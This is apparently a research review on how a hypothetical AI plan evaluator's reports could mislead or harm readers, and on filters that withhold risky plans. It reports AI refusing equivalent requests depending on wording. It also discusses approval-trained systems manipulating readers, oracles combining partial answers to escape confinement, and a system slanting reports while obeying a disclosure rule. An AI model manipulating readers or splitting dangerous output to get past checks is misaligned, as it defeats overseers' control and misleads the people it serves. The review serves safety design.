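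Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

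The 1-point result comes from the covert condition, in which people were using a chatbot for other things. An official who asks how to stop an epidemic, by contrast, reads the answer closely and then decides. The result is therefore reassuring about background slants, such as the tone of a route planner, but less informative about a report on which a decision depends. The 21-point result may overstate the effect of unintended slants, because somebody designed that conversation to persuade.

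Removing the aim to persuade may leave most of the persuasive effect in place. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, studied conversations in which an AI argued against conspiracy theories that people believed. When they told the AI to inform people instead of persuading them, belief still fell by 11.6 points out of 100, within about 0.6 points of the drop when they told it to persuade. The effect shrank substantially only when they told the AI to persuade without facts or arguments. The informative version still presented evidence on one side of the question, so its choice of facts seems to have mattered more than the instruction to persuade.

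A detailed plan contains many checkable claims, and an explanation of why it ranked first is mostly a list of points in its favour. A report with both could persuade readers about as much as deliberate advocacy does, although no experiment has measured this for plans. This helps when the plan is good, but readers who cannot tell true claims from false ones will accept a mistaken plan almost as readily.

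When nobody intends to mislead, the slants in different reports at least have no reason to serve a common purpose. Random slants would roughly cancel out over a million driving routes, but not for a peace settlement, which a few people read once. A model that habitually makes weak options sound better would slant every report the same way, so those slants would not cancel out either.

### Whether wording can manipulate without an aim

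One view is that manipulation requires intent. Farquhar and colleagues define a system's influence on something as intentional if the system has an incentive to control that thing and does influence it. By this definition, a hypothetical plan evaluator cannot manipulate its readers, whatever its text does to them, but the program that drove the dying patient to despair did manipulate the patient. A system trained on approval can also manipulate readers, even if no engineer wanted it to, because its score depends on their reactions. The definition is practical because designers can apply it to a diagram of the system without guessing at a machine's state of mind.

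A system that imitates people can pick up wording they chose for a purpose the system doesn't have. A report function that learned from sales brochures might call every plan a last chance to act because brochures use that wording. The copywriters chose it to hurry their customers, and it would hurry the system's readers too.

On another view, wording is misleading if it bypasses the reader's judgement, even if nobody intended it to. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, describes persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as skipping that process by deceiving them. Deceiving usually implies intent, but a frame can bypass people's judgement without anyone deceiving them. Tversky and Kahneman's students had no chance to inspect the reason for their choice, because each saw only one description.

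One objection to this view is that every text has some frame, so all writing would seem to count as manipulative. Defenders can reply that only some frames change what readers choose, and that readers would reject that influence if they saw both versions. Defenders of the intent view have to accept that of two identical reports with identical effects, one may be manipulative and the other not. They can answer that the systems behind the reports will behave differently later, since a system that slants its reports on purpose will look for a new slant when its operators ban the old one.

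American consumer law offers a way to avoid the dispute. According to Quan's summary of the Federal Trade Commission's standard, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to a decision, whether or not anyone intends to mislead. Quan argues that inflated AI summaries may meet this standard.

The definition of manipulation determines whether one can say that a hypothetical plan evaluator never manipulates anyone, and how designers would check. If manipulation requires intent, they can examine the training and scoring for incentives to manipulate. If bypassing judgement is enough, they have to show different wordings to different readers and compare their choices, as Tversky and Kahneman did. The harm is the same under either definition, since the choice of wording in the epidemic example makes a difference of 5 lives.

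Whether the evaluator has an aim does matter for the remedy. Farquhar and colleagues compare two ways to protect a code repository from deletion. Making users type out a command before they can delete it prevents accidents but does not stop an intruder, while a secret password protects against both. A rule that every report must state both the survivors and the deaths is like the typed command. It should work on an evaluator that slants its reports only by accident, but a system that steers outcomes could obey the rule and slant something else.

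## What readers do with rejected, partial and altered plans

The evaluator scores a plan on what would happen if it were carried out. But readers may also stop halfway, copy one part, change a step, reject the plan but remember it, or pass it on, and the score reflects none of these responses.

How often people say they follow a machine's advice is a rough guide to how often they act on it. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had 2,302 people in Britain talk to the language model GPT-4o for 20 minutes, most of them about their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of the people who had discussed these problems said they had followed the advice, as did 62 per cent of those with the most severe problems. But 59.5 per cent of a control group, who had only talked about their hobbies, also said they had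 followed the chatbot's advice, so some people may count things they would have done anyway. The percentages also don't show how much of the advice each person carried out.

Whether readers adopt a plan depends partly on how it is explained. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when its justification was bad. An excellent plan with a poor explanation may therefore be unlikely to be carried out in full.

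### Stopping halfway

Suppose a county wants better health care in a remote valley. The top-ranked plan replaces the old clinic with a larger one on the same site, so the old clinic has to close before the new one can open. Finishing the plan is worth 100. The table shows what the county gains or loses if it stops earlier. Releasing the plan does harm if the chance of completion is below the figure in the last column, assuming that every county that fails to finish stops at that stage and that the text has no other effects.

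| Last stage completed | Share of the plan | Value if the county stops there | Break-even chance of completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designs drawn up | 25% | −5 | 5% |
| Old clinic demolished | 50% | −60 | 37.5% |
| New building finished but not staffed | 75% | −80 | 44% |
| New clinic open | 100% | +100 | |

With *G* for the gain from finishing and *L* for the loss from stopping, the last column is

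break-even chance = *L* / (*L* + *G*)

At the midpoint this is 60/160, or 37.5 per cent. A county that has done three quarters of the work is worse off than one that has done half, because it has also paid for a building it can't use. Getting further also doesn't guarantee finishing. In the laboratory trial with novices, for example, the AI group was ahead at nearly every intermediate step but did not finish more often.

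Counties would stop at different stages. If each of the four stages has the same chance of going ahead, the plan breaks even when that chance is about 65 per cent. At that rate, only 18 per cent of counties finish, but 58 per cent give up before the demolition and lose little or nothing. To judge whether a plan is safe to release, a designer therefore needs to know where people are likely to stop as well as how often.

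Changing the order of the steps can reduce the risk. Suppose the county could first open a temporary clinic nearby. The finished plan would then be worth only 90, but stopping at the worst point would cost just 15. The evaluator ranks this version second. If counties that fail always stop at the demolition in the original plan, and at the worst point in the safer one, the original is better only when the chance of completion is above 82 per cent. At 62 per cent, the share of Luettgau and colleagues' participants who followed advice on their most severe problems, releasing the original is worth 39 and releasing the safer version 50. (A planner that did take stopping into account might instead favour plans that nobody is able to stop, which would be worse.)

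The county might also ask the evaluator for advice again after the demolition. Silence would now leave the valley with no clinic, so finishing has an execution value of 160, compared with 100 for the whole plan at the start. The advice to continue is correct, but an official who sees the score rise could easily think the project is going better than expected, when the score has risen only because the old clinic is gone.

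### Copying one part

Readers often carry out only the part of a plan that is cheapest or easiest to see. Suppose a plan to cut heating bills in old flats is to seal the draughts and fit ventilation. Doing both is worth 10 per flat. Sealing alone is worth −20, because damp and mould then damage the flat. Sealing is cheap and ventilation is not, so some owners will only seal. If 60 owners do both and 40 only seal, the first group gains 600 and the second loses 800. Publishing the plan does more good than harm only if the owners who do both outnumber those who only seal by more than two to one.

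Design researchers have studied a similar habit called design fixation. *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (2024) describes the usual experiment, in which one group gets a design problem with an example solution and another gets only the problem. People who see the example tend to copy its features, even ones that don't suit the task. According to *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026), designers who see successful examples often imitate how they look instead of using the elements that make them work. These studies are about designs for products and images, but a plan that someone reads before making their own is also an example solution. If a plan's most important step is a dull one, such as the ventilation, readers will probably not copy it unless the text explains what it is for.

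### Changing a step

A reader who changes a step may improve the plan. The driver on her way to the airport may avoid a lane because she knows it floods after rain, a fact missing from the evaluator's data. If she adds this change to her request, as Karnofsky expected users to do, the evaluator scores the altered plan as a new plan. This works only if the reader realises that the change matters enough to ask about.

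Small changes that nobody thinks to report are a bigger problem, because an evaluator that assumes exact execution can favour plans with no margin for error. Suppose a ship has to cross a sandbar. Each tonne of cargo adds 0.1 to the result, up to 1,000 tonnes. With any more, the ship runs aground and the result is −300. A hypothetical plan evaluator recommends exactly 1,000 tonnes, for a score of 100. But if the dockers' loads are off by up to 5 per cent in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely, the ship runs aground half the time and the average result is about −101. Recommending 950 tonnes would score only 95, but the ship would never run aground, and the average result would also be 95.

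The evaluator would leave a margin for an uncertain tide, because the tide is part of the world it predicts, but not for the dockers' mistakes, because it assumes that they load what the plan says. Designers could fix this fault by having the evaluator assume ordinary human error at each step. The plan's score would then no longer be its execution value as defined here, but it would still not reward wording for its effect on the reader, provided that the assumed errors don't depend on the wording.

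### Passing it on

People who pass on a plan usually shorten it. Suppose that the part about ventilation in the plan for the flats has a 70 per cent chance of surviving each retelling, and that everyone does what they hear. Owners who read the original gain 10 each. Those who hear it from a reader gain an average of only 1, since 30 per cent of them seal their flats without ventilating them. Those who hear it third-hand lose an average of about 5. Only the intended readers' results count as uptake, so everyone else's belong in *S*, with the plan's other side effects.

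Some evidence suggests that people are selective about what they pass on. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. The AI could raise belief as well as lower it. But when participants then wrote mock social media posts, the arguments against the theory had a large positive effect on the posts, while the arguments for it had little effect. Later corrections also reversed the rise in belief.

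This is reassuring about false claims, at least when people can pass them on only by posting publicly, but less reassuring about plans. A dangerous plan that works consists of true information, so if people share accurate material more readily, they may share that plan too. A correction can undo a false belief, but it can't make readers forget a method that works.

### Rejecting a plan but remembering it

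A reader who rejects a plan has still read it. The closest experiments on what such a reader takes away are about opinions. In March 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci and five colleagues published two experiments, with 2,582 participants in total, in *Science Advances* on writing tools that suggest the next words. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes how the experiments worked.

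In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on whether schools should use standardised tests. Some wrote without help. Others saw suggestions of about 24 words at a time from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had told to favour testing, and could accept them by pressing tab. A third group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing. All of them then gave their opinion on a five-point scale, among unrelated questions that hid the study's purpose. People who saw the suggestions were nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than those who wrote without help. The roughly 30 per cent who accepted no suggestions shifted too. The list of arguments had a weaker effect than the suggestions.

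The second experiment, with 1,097 people, measured participants' opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of people who got biased suggestions from GPT-4 moved towards the AI's side, while the control group's did not. The researchers warned some people about the bias beforehand and told others immediately afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three quarters of the people who got suggestions called them reasonable and balanced.

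The result for people who accepted no suggestions is the most relevant to rejected plans, but also the hardest to interpret. The researchers randomly assigned who saw suggestions, but participants chose whether to accept any, so those who accepted none may have differed from the control group from the start. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier experiment in which 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Those whose views conflicted with the AI's accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true in the 2026 experiment, people who accepted none probably started further from the AI's position than average, and a simple comparison with the control group would understate how far they moved.

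People who accept no suggestions may still agree with the argument but prefer to put it in their own words, or they may take an idea from it without noticing. Jakesch and colleagues found a smaller effect on opinion overall, of about 0.2 standard deviations. After writing with an AI that favoured social media, 45 per cent of participants said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who wrote without help.

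Neither study followed people long enough to show whether the change lasted. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of a persuasive conversation remained a month later. In a longer follow-up by some of the same researchers, most of the effect had gone within five to ten months. The effect may also start out smaller in everyday use, as in the eight-week chatbot experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla.

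### From opinions to plans

Several differences make it hard to apply these results to plans. The researchers deliberately biased the suggestions, whereas a hypothetical plan evaluator has no side to take. The suggestions also appeared in the middle of people's own sentences, and Williams-Ceci told Dolan that writing in a more biased way probably helped change what people thought. Someone reading a plan isn't usually writing it. A report on a plan is more like the list of arguments, which had the weaker effect.

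Warnings might also work better for plans than they did for autocomplete. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some people before a political conversation that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, this warning reduced the change in their opinions by about 48 per cent, or roughly 2 points on a 100-point scale. Perhaps people can resist an argument more easily than words that appear as they type, although nobody has tested this. An honest evaluator couldn't use the same warning, because it has no motive to persuade. It could say that it ranked the plan assuming people would carry it out exactly, which is true and probably more useful.

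Changing someone's opinion is also different from getting them to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models talk to people in Britain about real petitions. In two experiments with 14,779 people, the conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. But the models and strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that most increased signing. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. With so few data points, the researchers could have missed a moderate correlation. Still, the strategy of giving people information about the issue had the largest effect on opinions and the smallest on signing.

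Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the effect on signing appeared mainly among those who already supported it. If plans work the same way, a reader who rejects a plan may come to think better of it without acting on it. The readers most likely to act would be those who already wanted to do something similar, including those with bad intentions. Signing a petition takes a minute, though, so the result may not hold for plans that take years.

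The opinion experiments also leave out much of what a reader keeps. An official who turns down the plan for the dam still knows the dam's weak point and can write it down, whereas opinions fade. Judgements other than opinions can change as well. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that people who repeatedly interact with a biased AI become more biased themselves. An official who rejects a hundred harsh plans might come to find a moderately harsh one normal, but this is a guess that researchers would have to test with plans.

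### Lists of runners-up

In the passage in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, Karnofsky wanted his tool to report other high-scoring actions along with the best one. Such a list lets readers see what they would give up by choosing something else, and they may find a plan that suits them better for reasons the utility function leaves out. *Innovating with Generative AI* describes a comparable benefit in design contests. Designers who can see the leading entries produce work that is better on average, but much less original, than the work in contests where designers can't see them.

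A list also shows the reader every plan on it, including the ones the evaluator ranks lower and the ones the reader will reject. Armstrong imagined asking a tool to prevent human suffering. The first plans listed would be to kill everyone with engineered plagues, nuclear weapons and nanobots, in that order, and the good solutions might not appear at all. Such a list would alert the designers to a bad utility function, but Armstrong noted that it also has to be safe to read. This one would not be safe for everyone to read, because it ranks ways to kill everyone by how well they would work.

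In the flood example, releasing only the plan for the dam, the evaluator's first choice, is worth 8, and releasing only the plan for the river banks is worth 47. If the evaluator lists both, the town may see that the banks are the safer project and choose them, but saboteurs can still read about the dam's weak point. If that does the same harm of 30 whichever plan the town chooses, the list is worth 47 − 30 = 17, which is better than the dam plan alone but much worse than the banks plan alone. If the town chooses the dam anyway, the list is worth slightly less than the dam plan alone, because the text about the banks also does a little harm.

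Each plan added to a list usually brings less benefit than the one before, but it may do just as much harm. Suppose the second plan has a 20 per cent chance of being the one the reader prefers, the third has an 8 per cent chance, and finding a preferred plan is worth 50. The average benefit of adding a plan is then 10 for the second and 4 for the third. If stating each plan does harm of 5, the list should stop at two plans.

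The next-best plans are often minor variations on the best one, like the many ways of killing everyone in Armstrong's list. Ten variations give the reader little choice and may describe the same dangerous method ten times. A list with the best plan of each kind would be shorter and more useful. The evaluator could also describe each runner-up in only a sentence or two. "Rebuild the dam, which is dangerous if left unfinished" is enough for the town to compare the two projects, and it doesn't tell a saboteur where to put the charge. For some plans, though, the general idea is the dangerous part, so even a one-sentence description would reveal it.

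### The reviewer reads first

Designers may want a person to check each plan before it goes to anyone else. This prevents most of the harm that depends on the number of readers. In the earlier example, a plan that reached 10,000 people did an expected 200 units of harm. If a single reviewer, as likely to misuse it as any of those readers, stops the plan, the expected harm is 0.02 units, because the reviewer has still read it. Over a year, a reviewer who stops 250 such plans accounts for an expected 5 units. He has also read more dangerous plans than almost anyone else, which makes him a target for bribery or theft. Careful vetting lowers the chance of misuse, although a reviewer with the expertise to judge a plan is also better able to carry it out.

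The reviewer's own judgement may change too. Courts have long told jurors to ignore inadmissible evidence, relying on them to disregard what they have heard. Temple Law School's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain* quotes a review of many studies, which found that such evidence still had a small but robust effect on verdicts after the judge's instruction. When the evidence favoured the prosecution, the instruction worked less well if the judge gave no reason or said only that the evidence had been obtained illegally. An official who rejects a plan and then must choose between others is in a similar position. If the plan is rejected because one of its claims is false, telling the official so probably helps.

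Reading a false claim several times can make it seem more accurate. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect, and *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* covers 182 studies of it. Content moderators, who review harmful posts for technology companies, may be especially exposed. *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* reports that prompting moderators to think about accuracy protected them. A reviewer of plans could likewise rate each claim as true or false on first reading, before deciding on the whole plan.

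Accuracy ratings don't stop true information from influencing readers, and a reviewer who later writes his own plan may copy features of the ones he rejected. An organisation can reduce this risk by keeping reviewers out of the later decision, but it loses the advice of the people who know the options best. It can also split a plan so that no reviewer sees all of it, but a reviewer who sees only the demolition or only the draught sealing can't judge whether the whole plan is safe. Protecting the first reader as well requires a program to check the text before any person sees it.

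## Filters that predict the harm of releasing a plan

A delivery-aware filter is a separate check that predicts the harm of releasing a plan before anyone reads it, and can withhold the plan. This prediction requires a model of the readers and of everyone they might tell, whereas a check that only examines the text needs just a rule about what the text may contain.

### Lists of permitted answers

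Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle can give only answers from a list, after its designers have made sure that none of them could lead people to release it from confinement. The strictest list is "yes" and "no". A longer one could contain every message below a certain length, if the designers can estimate how long the shortest dangerous message would be. Neither list requires a prediction at the moment an answer is released, but the designers need to know what is dangerous when they write the list.

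For the town that wants protection from floods, the list might be "rebuild the dam", "raise the river banks", "move the houses" and "do nothing". An answer from this list would help a saboteur little, but it would also give the town no designs, costs or order of work, which are much of the reason to ask a planner that is better than its users. A limit of 5 bits allows 32 different answers. A page of text carries thousands of bits, so nobody could check every possible page in advance.

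A list is better suited to a choice between known options. In one of Armstrong and O'Rourke's examples, the oracle picks the company whose shares will do best over the next week. With *N* companies on the list, and *r* for the rank that its choice achieves, it earns

reward = (*N* − *r*) / (*N* − 1)

The oracle earns 1 for naming the best company and 0 for naming the worst. Unlike the counterfactual oracle, it receives its reward after people have read the answer. If investors buy whatever it names, it can score well by naming the company that its answer would lift to the top. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions where publishing the answer doesn't change which answer is best. A hypothetical plan evaluator that chose from a list would have no incentive to pick an answer for the effect of publishing it.

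Rules about content apply the same idea more loosely, by banning some texts and allowing the rest. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the rules in an earlier version of the AI developer OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. One category, restricted content, includes information hazards and sensitive personal data. A model may not produce such content itself, but it may transform what a user has supplied, for example by translating it. This exception makes sense if the user already knows what the text says, but less so if the model turns the user's scattered notes into clear instructions.

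A program can apply a content rule if it can recognise the topic, but some dangerous texts are not about a banned topic. The plan for the dam is ordinary engineering, and its sentence about the weak point could also appear in a maintenance report.

### Training on the answer instead of the request

Developers can also train a model to write safer text. For years they mainly taught models to judge the request and then either answer in full or refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show how this goes wrong. They sent OpenAI's model o3 two requests for the same figures on igniting a firework compound. It answered the one that read like a technical exercise and refused the one that began "Tell me how to light".

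Their alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, judges the answer. The model first learns from examples to choose between three responses: a full answer, a safe completion that stays general and leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests something else. In the next stage, one grader scores each answer for safety, *s*, and another for helpfulness, *h*, both from 0 to 1. The model's reward is their product:

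reward = *h* · *s*

Suppose graders scored three reports on the plan for the dam. The full text is completely helpful but unsafe, with *h* = 1 and *s* = 0.2, so it gets 0.2. A version that omits the weak point has *h* = 0.8 and *s* = 1, and gets 0.8. A refusal that tells the town to hire an engineer has *h* = 0.3 and *s* = 1, and gets 0.3. Training would therefore favour the version that omits the weak point.

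The safety grader needs a written policy for each type of harm. Under the wrongdoing policy, it judges whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. This criterion is close to uplift, but the grader estimates it from the request and the answer, without observing what any reader does.

Yuan and colleagues compared the old and new methods on two otherwise similar models, and also compared o3 with GPT-5. Human reviewers judged answers to 2,000 real prompts about illicit behaviour. For the similar models, they rated 90 per cent of the new method's answers safe, compared with 87 per cent of the old method's. They found the new method's answer more helpful 53 per cent of the time and the old method's 30 per cent of the time; the rest were ties.

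The remaining unsafe answers were also less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7 per cent of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's. The two models differ in more than their safety training, so that training may not explain the whole gap.

OpenAI still uses the method, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports safe-completion rates for the model's actions as an agent as well as for its answers. The model can also apply a stricter boundary to users whom OpenAI has flagged as potentially high-risk, which takes some account of who is reading. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a variant that makes refusals more informative without changing the boundary between answering and refusing.

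In a plan evaluator, this training would apply to the report function and would work for harms that someone had thought to include in the policy. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) says models also need judgement in situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version describes minimising harm as respecting firm boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions.

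### Release compared with silence

Bengio and colleagues give an explicit formula for checking foreseeable consequences. Their system has a predictor, which answers questions with probabilities, and a separate piece of code that decides whether to release each answer. The code works in four steps:

1. The designers name a harm as a statement that will turn out true or false, such as "someone sabotages the dam".
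2. The predictor estimates *p*₁, the chance of the harm if the system releases the answer, and *p*₀, the chance if it withholds the answer. Everything else stays the same.
3. The code converts both chances to log-odds and subtracts one from the other. If the result is negative, it counts as zero.
4. If the result is at least α, a threshold the designers have chosen, the system withholds the answer and displays a notice that there is no prediction.

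The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Step 3 is therefore

rise in log-odds = ln(*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)) − ln(*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀))

Bengio and colleagues have in mind answers that are probabilities, such as a 30 per cent chance of rain. To use the formula for plans, a designer would replace the answer with the text of the plan. The comparison is then the same as in delivery value, except that it covers only the named harm.

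This filter needs much more information than a list or a content policy does, because it has to predict who will read the text, what they will do with it and what would have happened without it.

### Ratios and percentage points

Suppose that α is 0.5 and that two texts affect the same harm in different situations:

| | Chance under silence | Chance after release | Rise in log-odds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
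| First text | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.69 | Withhold |
| Second text | 20% | 25% | 0.29 | Release |

The second text raises the chance of harm by 5 percentage points. Over 10,000 such releases, texts like it would cause 500 extra harmful events, compared with 10 for texts like the first. The filter still withholds the first text and releases the second, because its threshold applies to the change in log-odds, which depends on the ratio of the new odds to the old. With α at 0.5, the filter releases any text that multiplies the odds of harm by less than about 1.65. The first text doubles them, and the second multiplies them by 1.33.

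How many percentage points this allows depends on the starting point:

| Chance under silence | Chance at which the filter starts to withhold | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.165% | 0.065 points |
| 20% | 29.2% | 9.2 points |
| 50% | 62.2% | 12.2 points |
| 90% | 93.7% | 3.7 points |

Using ratios makes sense for rare disasters. A filter that allowed any rise of less than one percentage point would release a text that raised the chance of a catastrophe from 0.1 to 1 per cent. The log-odds of that catastrophe rise by 2.3, far above the threshold. Using ratios also cancels some of the predictor's errors. If it estimates both chances in the first case at twice their true value, the log-odds still rise by about 0.69.

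The scale works poorly for common harms. If 20 per cent of a town's cellars flood each year, a text that raises this to 25 per cent does a lot of damage, but the filter lets it through. The scale also needs a very accurate predictor when the harm is rare and the errors affect only one of the two estimates. The predictor has to distinguish 0.1 per cent from 0.2 per cent, or one event in 1,000 from two, and past records may contain too few cases to learn from. A designer could use both kinds of limit and withhold a text that exceeds either, for example a rise of 0.5 in log-odds or of one percentage point. That filter would withhold both texts in the example.

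Very small chances cause a further problem. The log-odds of a zero chance are infinite, so Bengio and colleagues set a small minimum probability and raise anything below it to that minimum. If the minimum is one in 10,000, a text that raises the chance of a disaster from one in a million to one in 20,000 does not change the result, although it makes the disaster fifty times as likely. For the worst disasters, the minimum has to be very small.

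### Naming the harm and relying on silence

Bengio and colleagues call deciding what counts as harm a difficult normative question and don't try to answer it. They say a definition that could withstand a system optimising against it would arguably solve the whole problem of aligning AI with human values. Their filter's definition can be imperfect because only the filter uses it, and the predictor's training doesn't reward finding its gaps. The designers can also write it in ordinary language. If a statement has several possible meanings, the predictor is supposed to take all of them into account, so a dangerous meaning pushes the result towards withholding.

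Even a seemingly minor change in how the harm is defined can reverse the filter's decision. Suppose the text of the plan for the dam raises the chance of sabotage from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, and that sabotage would flood the town. If the harm is defined as "someone sabotages the dam", the rise is 0.69 and the filter withholds the plan. If the harm is instead "the town floods", which has a 20 per cent chance when the plan is withheld, the same text raises it to about 20.1 per cent. That is a rise of 0.006, so the filter releases the plan. The danger to the town is the same in both cases, but under the broad definition the added risk is small relative to the existing risk of floods. Designers would do better to check many specific harms separately, though they may leave some out.

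The filter also relies on the assumption that withholding a plan is safe. Bengio and colleagues state this assumption and say that situations where withholding is risky need a separate analysis. Suppose the river is already rising and the plan for the banks would probably save the town, but releasing its text would double a small chance of vandalism. A filter that checks for vandalism will withhold the plan regardless of the flood risk. Adding "the town floods" as a second harm doesn't help, because the filter counts a reduction in flood risk as zero, so it can't offset the increased risk of vandalism.

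The notice that replaces a withheld answer can draw attention to what the system is hiding. The chance of harm when the system displays this notice, *p*₀, therefore includes any harm that results from readers' reactions to it. If the notice prompts saboteurs to look for the dam's weak point, *p*₀ goes up and the difference in risk between releasing and withholding the plan gets smaller. The filter may then release the plan because withholding it is almost as dangerous.

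### Answers that are safe one at a time

The threshold α applies to each answer separately. Bengio and colleagues also set a limit, A_safe, on how much all the system's answers together may raise the log-odds of the harm over the whole period of use, compared with a system that always withholds its answers. They call a predictor dangerous if it exceeds this limit even with the filter in place.

Answers that each pass the filter can together make a harm much more likely. Suppose a system gives 20 answers, each answer raises the log-odds of a harm by 0.4, and these increases add up. Each answer passes a filter with α set to 0.5, but together they raise the log-odds by 8, which would take the probability of the harm from 0.1 per cent to about 75 per cent.

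If the total limit is 1 and the system gives at most 20 answers, designers could lower α to 0.05. They could also keep a running budget, in which an answer that uses 0.4 leaves 0.6 for the rest. Bengio and colleagues suggest both approaches for a system used for a limited period, but leave the details to future work. Designers would first have to show how the effects of separate answers combine.

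A list of permitted answers has the same weakness. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine a question with 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits, but the designers trust messages of only 5 bits. The designers could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. If nobody can check the first half until the second arrives, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore advise splitting a question only if people can verify each part, and reward the oracle for it, before asking for the next.

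Their oracles want to escape and combine their answers deliberately. A hypothetical plan evaluator would produce dangerous combinations by accident. One plan for a museum might explain how to save electricity by switching off half the cameras at night, and another how to deliver a large painting through the back door. A filter can detect the combination only if it has a record of earlier answers, which Bengio and colleagues allow but don't require. It also has to account for the possibility that two people may each ask for one part. OpenAI has a safeguard that combines signs of risk across conversations, because a single message often doesn't reveal what a person intends.

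### What the guarantee covers

Bengio and colleagues prove an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* · *R*

Suppose all the predictors that could exist before training are grouped by how well they fit the training target. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and *C* is the largest factor by which training could increase that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Nobody can compute either number directly, so the guarantee depends on arguments that both are small. The argument for *C* relies on consequence-invariant training.

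The argument for a small *R* is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In Bengio and colleagues' example, a chatbot gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, and the predictor has to misjudge 100 critical messages to each of them. If one predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 errors is 10 to the power of −20,000. Bengio and colleagues stress that this figure is only illustrative and that their theorem doesn't assume independence.

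This reasoning is much weaker for dangerous knowledge. A burglar who wants to exploit a flaw in a lock needs to read about it only once, so one mistake by the filter is enough. With the same illustrative figure, one in 100 predictors would make that mistake. Bengio and colleagues limit their argument to harms that are unlikely to follow from a single wrong prediction, so it doesn't cover many of the plans that a filter would most need to stop.

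They also exclude honest mistakes that come from too little data or computing power. If nothing in the data suggests that a certain joint in the dam is weak, even a perfectly honest predictor will predict no danger from a text that mentions it. The formula can account for deliberate misuse, since *p*₁ includes whatever saboteurs do with the text, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the filter will stop them. Even a predictor that makes the best possible use of its data might release too many slightly risky answers. The safety argument depends on the assumption that it would stay within the total limit, which designers would have to check for each system.

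### Tests on agents

Researchers have begun to test filters that predict consequences, but so far they have tested them on AI agents' actions, not on plans that people read. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) compared three arrangements. In the first, an agent acted without outside predictions. In the second, it could ask a predictor about the consequences of an action and could ignore the reply. In the third, the predictor checked each action and could block it, and the agent then had to propose another.

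The table shows scores out of 100 on office-type computer tasks. The safety score measures how well the agent stayed within its permitted tools, files and information flows.

| Model | Safety, no predictor | Safety, optional advice | Safety, blocking | Completion, no predictor | Completion, blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
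| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

Blocking made all four models safer on these tasks, by 2.7 to 10.1 points, but two of them completed noticeably less of their work. Optional advice made two models slightly less safe. In a second set of tests, on household tasks, blocking raised the share of tasks completed safely from 20.4 to 33.0 per cent for Gemini but lowered it for the other three models. Blocking used 6.3 times as much text processing on the computer tasks and 3.2 times as much on the household ones.

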